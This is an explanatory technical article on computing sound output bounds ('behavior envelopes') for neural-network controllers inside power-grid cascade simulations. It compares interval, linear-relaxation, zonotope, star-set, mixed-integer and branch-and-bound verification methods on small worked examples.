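# Reachable-set bounds on neural controllers as behavior envelopes in infrastructure models

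## What a behavior envelope is and why a cascade model might need one

A behavior envelope is a set of actions that replaces a neural network in a model of a larger system. The network controls physical equipment by mapping measurements, such as the power on each transmission line, to an action, such as an order to a battery. An analyst chooses a region of possible measurements and computes a set guaranteed to contain every action the network could return for measurements in that region. The analyst then simulates the whole grid to trace the consequences of the entire set, instead of the single action the network would have returned.

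The technique is useful for studying cascading failures, in which one component's breakdown overloads others. A cascade can produce measurements unlike any in the neural network's training data, and the network's past behavior is then a poor guide to what it will do.

### How a cascade model works

A cascade model is a simulation in which one component's failure shifts load to others, which may then fail. Power grids are the standard case. Large blackouts are rare. According to *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), they typically start with the failure of one or more transmission elements, followed by further outages. In extreme cases the grid splits into separate islands, as it did in Italy in 2003.

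The simplest grid models use the "DC" approximation, a linear description of how power divides among lines. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) gives its two laws: the power entering a node equals the power leaving it, and the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. Once the modeler fixes the power each node injects or draws, these laws determine the flow on every line. A line whose flow exceeds its thermal capacity trips (disconnects) at the next stage of the cascade.

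In an invented example, a city draws 300 MW from a distant power station over four parallel lines. The lines are electrically alike, but line 3 can carry only 140 MW, while the others can carry 200 MW each.

1. With all four lines in service, each carries 75 MW.
2. A storm takes out lines 1 and 2. Lines 3 and 4 now carry 150 MW each.
3. Line 3 is over its limit and trips.
4. Line 4 has to carry all 300 MW, trips as well, and the city loses its supply.

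Losing any single line would have left 100 MW on each of the other three, which is within every limit. Grid planners call this N-1 security. Titz and colleagues used only starting conditions that met this standard, so they began their cascades with double failures. For each pair of circuits in a simplified European grid, they removed the pair, recalculated the flows, and removed any overloaded lines, repeating the last two steps until no overload remained or the grid split. They simulated about 1.1 billion double outages for each emissions scenario. When the grid split, they estimated how fast each island's frequency would change with the formula f₀ΔP/(2E), where f₀ is 50 Hz, ΔP is the gap between generation and load, and E is the energy stored in rotating machines. They counted an island as blacked out if its frequency would change faster than 1 Hz per second. An island with 10 GW less generation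 than load and 250 GW·s of rotating energy would be exactly at that threshold.

Other models treat tripping as random. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation in which a line loaded to a fraction ρ of its limit never trips below ρ = 1, always trips at ρ = 1.5 or more, and trips with probability 2(ρ − 1) in between. Line 3 in the example, at 150/140 or about 1.07, would trip with about 14% probability in that round.

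According to *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the DC approximation does not capture reactive power or changes in voltage, and it assumes that the grid settles after each outage. It is still fairly accurate in the early stages of a cascade, before the grid loses dynamic stability. But Titz and colleagues note that voltage problems, more than overloaded lines, triggered the Iberian blackout of 2025, and a DC model cannot reproduce such a trigger.

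### The learned controller inside the loop

A learned controller is a trained neural network that maps measurements to control actions. The physical system under its control is the plant, and the two together, each acting on the other, form the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

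where x(t) is the state of the plant at step t, π is the network, and f is the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state.

Suppose the city in the example has a battery that can supply or draw up to 60 MW, and a neural network decides how much. If the battery supplies u MW, lines 3 and 4 each carry (300 − u)/2 MW after the storm. If u is 20 or more, line 3 stays within its 140 MW limit and the cascade ends. If u is 10, line 3 carries 145 MW and trips, and then line 4 trips too. The modeler cannot work out the next round without knowing something about what the neural network will do.

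Zhou and colleagues put the control policy itself into the cascade simulation. In each round, their program balances generation and load, computes the flows, applies the policy's action, computes the flows again, and only then trips overloaded lines. The policy takes the status and loading of every line as input and either orders one line opened or does nothing. On a five-bus test grid (a bus is a node where lines meet) with lines 1 and 4 already out, opening one more line stopped the cascade. They could solve that small case exactly, but for test grids of 14 and 118 buses they trained a neural network. Rounds in historical outages are typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which is how long such a controller has to act.

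On real grids, learned systems mostly advise people. China Daily (2025) described a dispatcher in Jiaxing who used an AI assistant to deal with a tripping fault after a typhoon. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents a European assistant that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make suggestions that grid operators can adopt. Its parent project also covers railways and air traffic. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) disclaimed any talk of autonomous operation at PJM, a large US grid operator. In a pilot in China's Xinchang County, however, a reinforcement-learning agent itself ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines were operating, by the company's account in Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). On the demand side, RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S.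 Electric Grid* reports that AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings has begun to come online.

RAND also warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represent poorly. A cascade is very likely to be such an emergency. If the battery's network learned from years of ordinary operation, nearly all its examples show four lines in service, a few show three, and none shows a line above about 110 MW. After the storm, it receives readings of zero for two lines and 150 MW for the other two. The network will still return an output, because it does so for any input, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be.

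Larger grids make this worse because they have more possible combinations of outages. A grid of 50 lines has 1,225 possible double outages, 19,600 triple outages and 230,300 quadruple outages, and a cascade moves through these larger outages. The loop adds to the difficulty because the controller's action in one round helps determine the state it meets in the next, so a poor action in an unfamiliar state can lead to an even less familiar one.

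Training the controller on simulated cascades, as Zhou and colleagues did, surely helps. There is also some evidence that grid controllers can cope with unfamiliar conditions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), controllers trained on a 14-bus grid ran without retraining on a grid they had not been trained on. Over 20 episodes they survived nearly to the end, and peak line loading averaged 0.84. But in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), other agents disturbed the inputs of an existing learned controller for grid congestion. Under one of these agents, three measures of performance all fell below 30% of their undisturbed level; under another, the controller held up well. The result therefore depends a good deal on which unfamiliar states are tested, and an average over 20 episodes cannot rule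 out a bad action in a state that none of them visited.

### One state, many states, every state

The most direct way to learn what a network will do is to run it. For a single, fully specified state, this gives an exact answer and takes very little compute. If the network returns 31 MW after the storm, line 3 carries 134.5 MW and holds, so the cascade model doesn't need an envelope.

But the modeler usually does not know the state so precisely. Suppose the battery's network also reads the battery's charge and a forecast of the next hour's demand, and the modeler knows only that the charge is between 30% and 90% and the forecast is between 250 and 350 MW. These ranges contain infinitely many possible states.

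The modeler could sample the region by drawing 3,000 states at random and running the network on each. If the network orders at least 20 MW every time, the modeler can be 95% confident that it orders less in no more than about 0.1% of states, weighted by the distribution used for the draw. That is good enough for many purposes, but a cascade does not draw its states at random, and it may repeatedly reach the states where the network orders less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* that simulation is often inconclusive when it finds no counterexample, because infinitely many trajectories are possible. Titz and colleagues could try every pair of circuits because there are finitely many, but continuous measurements can't be listed this way, and even a coarse grid of ten values for each of 20 measurements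 has 10²⁰ points.

The third option is to bound the output over the whole region. The analyst uses the network's weights to compute a lower and an upper limit on u that hold at every state in the region, usually by carrying bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose the limits are 22 and 46 MW. Line 3 then carries between 127 and 139 MW and does not trip, whatever the charge and forecast are within the region.

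Behavior envelopes draw on reachability analysis, a field in which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites work from as early as 1971. A reachable set is the set of all states or outputs that a system can attain from a given set of starting states and inputs. For the battery's network, it might be every order between 26 and 41 MW. For the closed loop, it is every state the grid could be in one step later. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) observes that computing such sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems under neural control. Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually has extra points. The range from 22 to 46 MW over-approximates the range from 26 to 41. A behavior envelope is an over-approximation of a controller's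 outputs over a region of states, used in place of the controller.

A method is sound if its computed set never omits a possible behavior of the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the battery's hardware limits, −60 to 60 MW, form a sound envelope without any analysis of the network. But those limits put line 3 anywhere between 120 and 180 MW, a range too wide to be useful. A sound envelope's usefulness depends on its conservatism, the excess of the computed set over the true one. In the example, the computed range is 24 MW wide and the true range is 15 MW wide, so the excess is 9 MW.

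Overly conservative bounds can leave a modeler unable to tell whether a line trips. If a cruder method had returned bounds of 14 and 50 MW, line 3's load would range from 125 to 143 MW, which crosses its 140 MW limit. The line is safe because the neural network never orders less than 26 MW, but the modeler could not tell that from these bounds. Refining them may settle the case, but a range that crosses the limit is not evidence that an overload can happen.

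The horizon is the length of time, or the number of control steps, over which the analyst computes the sets. The guarantee does not extend beyond it. In a cascade, each round of outages changes the line loadings, so it needs a new region and a new envelope. Longer horizons tend to make the sets less precise. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that applying a one-step method repeatedly may produce a coarse result. Zhang and colleagues review a different family of methods that can prove safety over unlimited time. These methods look for a function whose boundary no trajectory can cross on its way to the unsafe states, but the search can be inconclusive.

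### What an envelope does and does not assert

An envelope is a claim that the controller's output lies inside the set for every state in the envelope's region, so no other output can occur there in the model. The claim does not cover states outside the region, which a cascade may reach, or physics that the modeler left out, such as voltage collapse in a DC model.

A behavior envelope doesn't show how likely any output inside it is. In the example, the midpoint of 22 and 46 MW is not a best guess, and an order of 22 MW is impossible. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "unknown-but-bounded" because the analyst has limits but no statistics. In *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025) describe a mathematical framework that accommodates it, using models in which the next state belongs to a set of possible states. They recommend these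 models for uncertain control responses and ambiguous switching, but add that the approach remains relatively underexplored in power systems.

An envelope gives only a range, so it fits awkwardly with cascade studies that aim at a risk figure. Zhou and colleagues, for example, train their policy to minimize an expected loss, which requires probabilities. Under their tripping rule, a load on line 3 between 125 and 143 MW gives a trip probability between 0 and about 4% in that round, with no grounds for preferring one value to another. A modeler who wants a single expected figure has to run the network on sampled states, which may miss the rare ones.

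## Bounding a network's output over a region of states

Methods for computing the limits that make up an envelope differ mainly in how much information about the state they carry from one layer of the network to the next. Carrying more usually gives tighter limits but takes longer.

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), written ReLU(z). It passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the analyst knows that z lies between l and u for every state in the region. There are three cases:

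- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and outputs 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron may be on in some states and off in others. Such a neuron is unstable.

If no neuron is unstable over the region, the network is a weighted sum there, and its exact limits are easy to find. Nearly all the difficulty comes from unstable neurons.

A controller with two neurons is enough to compare the methods. Neuron A computes ReLU(x + 1), neuron B computes ReLU(x), and the controller outputs the difference:

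p(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]

Here x might be a scaled line loading and p a scaled order to a battery. When x is negative, B outputs 0, so p equals x + 1 and rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, p equals (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range of p is therefore [0, 1].

### Intervals

Interval propagation replaces each value in the network with a range and computes each layer's ranges from the previous layer's. Subtracting the range [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying a range by a negative weight swaps its ends. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

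In the example, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so A's output lies in [0, 2]. B's output lies in [0, 1]. The difference therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range.

An output of 2 would require A to output 2, which happens only at x = 1, and B to output 0, which happens only when x is 0 or less, so no state produces it. The calculation doesn't rule it out because it keeps only a separate range for each neuron, and those ranges don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x.

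The method is sound because each rule returns a range containing every result the operation could give for inputs in the given ranges. The initial ranges contain every state in the region, so each later range contains every value that can occur at that point in the network for those states. The method takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

In deeper networks the excess builds up from layer to layer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits against changes in brightness and contrast. Interval arithmetic certified none of the inputs, while their method, which carries much more information, certified some. Intervals are still useful during training, where speed matters most. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition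 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks trained with interval propagation to make them easier to verify.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps x in the calculation. It replaces an unstable neuron by two straight lines, one that never goes above the neuron's output and one that never goes below it. Li and colleagues give the lines for a neuron whose z lies between l and u:

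αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the neuron's outputs at l and u, which are 0 and u. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1. Neurons that are always on or always off need no lines, because their output is already linear.

In the example, A is always on, so its output is exactly x + 1. B is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its output lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. Since the controller subtracts B's output, the upper limit on p uses B's lower line and the lower limit uses B's upper line:

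p(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x

p(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2

Over [−1, 1], the lower line never drops below 0, and the upper line peaks at 2 − α, when x = 1. A lower slope of α = 0 gives the range [0, 2], and α = 1 gives [0, 1], which is exact. The bounds improve on intervals because αx cancels part of x + 1, which is possible only while both are expressions in the same x.

CROWN is a procedure that does this for deep networks. It works backward from the output:

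1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each unstable neuron by one of its lines. For an upper limit, use the upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower limit, do the opposite.
3. Each line is an expression in z, and z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
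4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. Then evaluate the result over the region, taking each input at whichever end of its range gives the worst case.

The terms cancel when the analyst collects them. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes roughly as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation of training. The procedure also needs l and u for every neuron. The analyst can get these by running the same backward pass for each neuron in turn or, with less computation, from intervals, as *BaB-prob* (2025) describes.

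The best slope depends on the rest of the network. For p, the upper limit 2 − α falls as α rises, so the slope 1 is best. For the function −ReLU(x) on the same region, the upper limit is α, so the slope 0 gives the exact answer and the slope 1 gives a limit that is too high by 1. alpha-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, as training does with weights. For p, these steps move α toward 1.

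The result is sound for every α from 0 to 1 because each line holds at every z between l and u, and the sign rule in the second step accounts for negative weights reversing inequalities. A poor choice of slopes or an optimization that stops early loosens the limits, but they remain valid.

Even the best slopes can leave some excess. Suppose x can range over [−2, 1]. The true range of p is still [0, 1], but A is now unstable too, and its upper line is 2(x + 2)/3. The upper limit on p is the largest value of 2(x + 2)/3 − αx, which is the larger of 2 − α (at x = 1) and 2α (at x = −2). This limit is smallest at α = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of −1/3, so the best linear relaxation returns [−1/3, 4/3].

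Linear bounds also work for smooth functions. Li and colleagues bound a sine curve with tangents and secants, and a product of two variables with planes. One program can then bound a network together with the equations of the plant it controls, which matters for analyzing the closed loop.

### Sets carried from layer to layer

An analyst can also carry a whole set of points through the network. The main advantage is that a set can record how outputs move together. Suppose a network controls two batteries and orders 20 + 10e MW from one and 20 − 10e MW from the other, where e depends on the state and lies between −1 and 1. The total is always 40 MW. Separate ranges of 10 to 30 MW for each battery would allow totals from 20 to 60 MW, and a cascade model might then predict overloads that cannot happen.

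A zonotope is a set of this kind. It consists of all points c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, where c is a center, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each factor e takes any value in [−1, 1]. Applying a layer's weighted sums to a zonotope produces another zonotope with no loss of precision. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the method bounds the output between two parallel lines and adds a new factor to cover the gap between them.

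In the example, x = e₁ and A outputs 1 + e₁. B's output lies between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so it equals e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4 for some e₂. Subtracting gives

p = 3/4 + e₁/2 − e₂/4

The two factors can move p by at most 3/4 in either direction, so the range is [0, 1.5]. Linear relaxation with a lower slope of 1/2 gives the same range, because parallel lines must have the same slope.

Star sets add linear conditions on the factors. These can confine the point (x, b), where b is B's output, to the triangle given by b ≥ 0, b ≥ x and b ≤ (x + 1)/2. In this triangle, x + 1 − b ranges from 0 to 1, so the star set gives the exact range. Finding those limits requires linear programs (optimizing a linear expression under linear conditions), and a large network may need very many of them. On the wider region [−2, 1], star sets built from triangles give [−1/3, 4/3], the same as the best linear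 relaxation.

Star sets can also be exact. The method splits the set in two at each unstable neuron, one part where the neuron is on and one where it is off, so the number of sets can double each time. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool NNV therefore starts with a loose approximation, moves to a tighter one if that fails, and uses the exact method only when possible.

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the factors, so the set can be curved. On [−1, 1], the parabola x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of ReLU(x). Replacing B by this parabola plus an error term gives

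p = 15/16 + e₁/2 − e₁²/2 − e₂/16

which ranges from −1/8 to 9/8. The upper limit is better than the ordinary zonotope's 1.5, and the lower limit is slightly worse than its 0. The methods are thus not in a strict order of precision, and which one is tighter can depend on the network and even on which end of the range matters.

For smooth networks, the choice of polynomial strongly affects how tight the bounds are. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near one point but can be very inaccurate away from it. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function evenly over a whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. The difference affects controllers with sigmoid gates, which smoothly blend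 one control mode into another. The sharper the switch, the narrower the region a Taylor polynomial can cover, and the region is narrowest where the controller switches. The two kinds of polynomial gave identical results in 280 paired runs on systems whose equations are themselves polynomials.

All these sets are sound for the same reason. The method starts with a set containing every value that can occur before an operation, and computes a new set containing the operation's result for every point in the first. The new set therefore contains every value that can occur after the operation. Repeating this argument layer by layer covers the whole network. Xie and Alanwar also apply it to successive time steps, though the excess may then grow with each step.

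### Exact encoding

A ReLU neuron has only two modes, on and off, so a variable δ that equals 0 or 1 can describe it exactly. For an unstable neuron with output y, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, then y ≥ 0 and y ≤ uδ force y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) force y = z, and y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. These conditions for every unstable neuron, together with the weighted sums between layers, form a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The analyst uses a solver to find the largest and smallest possible output.

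For B in the example, δ = 0 means that x is at most 0, so p = x + 1 lies between 0 and 1. When δ = 1, p is exactly 1. The output range is therefore [0, 1], and it remains [0, 1] on the wider region, where the relaxations overestimated the range.

The solver usually avoids trying every combination of δ's. It divides the problem by fixing some of them and bounds what is left with a linear relaxation (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022, *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*). Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the four conditions into the triangle of the star-set method, so the solver starts from a star set's precision and improves on it. The solver works better when l and u are tight, so for smaller networks the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN computes them with alpha-CROWN before it sets up the mixed-integer program.

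Because the conditions describe the network exactly, the solver's final answer is the true range. If the analyst stops the solver early, it can still return a sound but conservative limit that covers all the combinations it has not ruled out.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines this encoding with zonotopes. Its hybrid zonotopes have some factors that vary continuously and others that can only be −1 or 1, which lets them represent a ReLU exactly. The analyst caps the number of two-valued factors. The method then ranks the unstable neurons by the area of their triangles, which is −lu/2, treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly, and relaxes the others. B's triangle, with l = −1 and u = 1, has an area of 0.5. A neuron with l = −0.01 and u = 1 has a triangle with an area of 0.005, so relaxing it would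 lose little precision.

### Splitting with branch and bound

Any of these methods gives tighter bounds if the region is divided into smaller parts, each part is bounded separately and the results are joined. Xiang and Johnson (2018) did this early on with a fixed set of boxes in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*. Splitting is sound because every state in the region belongs to at least one part, and the bounds for that part contain the network's output at that state.

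In the example, splitting [−1, 1] at 0 tightens the interval bound only a little. On [−1, 0], A lies in [0, 1] and B is 0, so p lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], A lies in [1, 2] and B in [0, 1], so p lies in [0, 2]. The combined bound is [0, 2]. Dividing [0, 1] into n equal pieces lowers the upper limit to 1 + 1/n, so getting within 0.01 of the true maximum takes 100 pieces.

Linear relaxation gains much more from the same split. Both neurons are stable on each side of 0, so both results are exact and the joined range is [0, 1]. A single split at 0 also gives exact bounds on the wider region [−2, 1]. Smaller parts have fewer unstable neurons, which are the only source of error in linear relaxation.

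Cutting every input into equal pieces quickly becomes impractical as the number of measurements grows. Branch and bound cuts only where it needs to. Suppose the analyst wants to prove that p never exceeds 1.2. The program computes an upper bound on p over the whole region. If that bound is 1.2 or less, the proof is finished. Otherwise the program splits the region in two, bounds p on each half, discards any half whose bound is 1.2 or less, and splits the rest again. The proof is complete when no parts are left. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at a time.

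The choice of which input to split matters a great deal. The simple rule is to split the input with the widest range. A better rule, which Li and colleagues usually prefer, is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound and split the input with the largest product. In the battery example, the charge ranges from 30% to 90% and the forecast from 250 to 350 MW. Suppose the linear bound changes by 0.3 MW for each percentage point of charge and by 0.05 MW for each MW of forecast. The forecast has the wider range, but the products are 18 MW for the charge and 5 MW for the forecast, so the program splits the charge.

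A program can also split on a neuron, treating "B is on" and "B is off" as separate cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that splitting alone may not help linear relaxation. In the example, if B is off, its output is 0 and p = x + 1. The largest value of x + 1 over [−1, 1] is 2, which is no better than the limit with slope 0, because the calculation leaves out the condition that B is off only when x is 0 or less.

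beta-CROWN puts that fact back. When x is 0 or less, −βx is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it keeps the upper limit valid:

p(x) ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x

For β between 0 and 1, the largest value over [−1, 1] is 2 − β, which falls to 1 at β = 1. beta-CROWN optimizes the β's together with the slopes α. With only one input, the analyst could have cut the region at 0 instead. In a deep network, however, the part of the input region where a neuron is off can have a complicated shape that no box matches.

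Other refinements remove parts of the region without splitting it. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the regions during branch and bound. For example, with the target of 1.2 and the upper line 1 + x from the slope α = 0, any state that breaks the target must have 1 + x > 1.2, so the program can discard every x up to 0.2. On the remaining part, both neurons are always on, so p is exactly 1 and the proof is finished.

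An envelope needs a range, so a yes-or-no answer about a target is less useful. Branch and bound can supply a range if the program also runs the network on individual states. Entesari and Fazlyab use it to bound the largest output from both sides. The certified upper limit falls as the parts get smaller, and the true maximum must be at least as large as any output at a tested state. The upper limit can therefore exceed the true maximum by no more than the difference between the limit and the largest tested output. For example, if the upper limit for p is 1.5 and running the network gives p(0.5) = 1, the limit is at most 0.5 too high.

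### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Exact verification checks whether any state in the region makes the network's output fall in a forbidden set. For p, it might check whether any x in [−1, 1] gives an output above 1.

The problem is in NP, meaning that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives the argument. A proposed solution is a state, and the check runs the network on that state in exact arithmetic to see whether the output is forbidden. This is fast because the state needs only a moderate number of digits.

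The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a ReLU network can encode logical puzzles. The standard puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some assignment of true and false meets all of them. To encode it, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. Two further pieces are needed:

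- The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 rules out in-between values.
- The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only case that breaks the condition "a or b or not c". It outputs 0 in every other case.

A state that makes all these expressions 0 solves the puzzle. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and with them every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe tests verifiers on questions with known answers, using 100 networks built on the same principle from puzzles with 2 to 100 variables.

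The result had been known for some time when Xiang and Johnson cited it in 2018, and later work shows that the problem remains hard even for severely restricted networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each layer, if the network can be deep. The problem becomes easy with one neuron in each layer.

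Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast and sound method must therefore give very loose bounds for some networks.

### What this means for the size of the network

A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, so 30 unstable neurons allow about a billion. With few inputs, many combinations cannot occur. Froese and colleagues give a bound on the number of regions where a network is linear that grows in proportion to n^(hd), where n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For two hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^(hd) is about 6 million with 2 inputs and about 10⁶⁸ with 20. They also show that, under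 a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case than going through the regions.

These are worst cases, and how hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on how many of its neurons are unstable over the region. The benchmark generator Relusplitter shows this by turning a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons and is harder to verify.

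Current tools can handle many networks of practical size. A standard test set for aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. The first verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per case. Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 verification problems for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It did not finish 2,994 of them (5%), and the rate for the worst network was 14%. These classifiers have thousands of inputs, far more than a small grid controller would, but a controller that reads every line in a large grid could have as many.

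The table gives the limits that each method returns for p on both regions. It also lists some of the competition's tools that use each method, based on the descriptions in Ladner and colleagues. The splitting rows assume a single cut at x = 0.

| Method | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−2, 1] | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | – |
| Intervals with splitting | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | Agate |
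| Zonotopes | [0, 1.5] | [−2/3, 5/3] | CORA and PyRAT, both with splitting |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | [0, 1] | [−1/3, 4/3] | SuperSimple |
| Star sets, triangle version | [0, 1] | [−1/3, 4/3] | NNV, n2v |
| Mixed-integer encoding | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | alpha-beta-CROWN on smaller networks |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | alpha-beta-CROWN, Bright |

Linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors did best in 2026, as it had the year before. Its unfinished runs are also useful for building an envelope. If the verifier runs out of time before answering a yes-or-no question, the bounds it has computed so far are still sound, and the analyst can use them as a wider envelope.

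### What a proof of this kind establishes

A completed proof covers every state in the region, including states never seen in training, because the calculation doesn't use the training data. Suppose the controller p was trained only on states between −1 and −0.5, where its output lies between 0 and 0.5. At x = 0.5 it outputs 1, twice its maximum on the training states. The envelope [0, 1] covers that output because the calculation included every state in [−1, 1]. The battery's limits of 22 and 46 MW also cover the unfamiliar readings after the storm, whether or not an order in that range is sensible.

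Testing cannot establish a bound on a network's output over a region of states, even with carefully chosen states. The tool SobolBox searches for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". The range it finds lies inside the true range, so it could miss a rare extreme.

A failed proof, such as a computed range that crosses a line's limit, doesn't show whether the property holds, and Xie and Alanwar's program then returns UNKNOWN. Only an actual state with a forbidden output shows that the property is false. The guarantee from a successful proof applies to the network as a mathematical function. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the controller rounds its numbers.

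## How the error grows over the time horizon

Each control step moves the plant, so the next envelope has to cover a new set of states. The previous step's calculation produces that set, including any overestimate. Over many steps, the computed sets may settle, widen slowly or widen rapidly, and they can widen rapidly even while the real plant moves steadily toward its target.

### One step, repeated

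Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, set out the calculation for a plant with linear physics:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c

Here x(t) is the state, u(t) is the controller's output, and A, B and c are known constants. The analyst starts with a set of possible states and does the following at each step:

1. Find every measurement the network could receive. If the sensors have a bounded error, this is the current set widened by that error.
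2. Bound the network over those measurements with linear relaxation, which gives one linear expression above the output and one below it.
3. Substitute these expressions for u in the plant's equation. For an upper limit on a state variable, use the upper expression where the variable's coefficient in B is positive and the lower expression where it is negative.
4. Find the largest and smallest value of each state variable over the current set, allowing for the worst disturbance.
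5. Enclose the next state in a box with those limits. This box is the current set for the next step.

After the third step, each limit is the maximum or minimum of a linear expression. A short formula computes this value directly over a box. For five steps of a small test system, the formula took 0.017 seconds and a general solver took 0.229 seconds, with identical results.

The procedure is sound for the same reason as the layer-by-layer methods, with time steps in place of layers, however loose the bounds are.

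### Losing the link between state and output

Suppose x is how far a battery's charge is from its target, in scaled units, and the controller corrects half of the difference at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t)

The charge can start anywhere in [−1, 1], an interval with a radius (half its width) of 1. Since x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), the true radius halves at each step and is about 0.001 after ten steps.

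Suppose the analyst passes the controller's output to the plant as a plain range. For x in [−1, 1], u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so x + u lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. But x + u can equal 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 0.5, and at x = 1 the controller returns −0.5. Every further step multiplies the radius by 1.5, so after ten steps it is about 58.

The range for u in this calculation is exact at every step. All the error growth comes from treating x and u as independent, the same fault that made interval propagation loose inside the network.

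With a linear relaxation, the analyst can instead describe the controller as u = −0.5x + e, where e is an unknown error between −0.1 and 0.1. The plant's equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, so each step halves the radius and adds 0.1.

| Step | True radius | u as a plain range | u as −0.5x + e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 0.3 |
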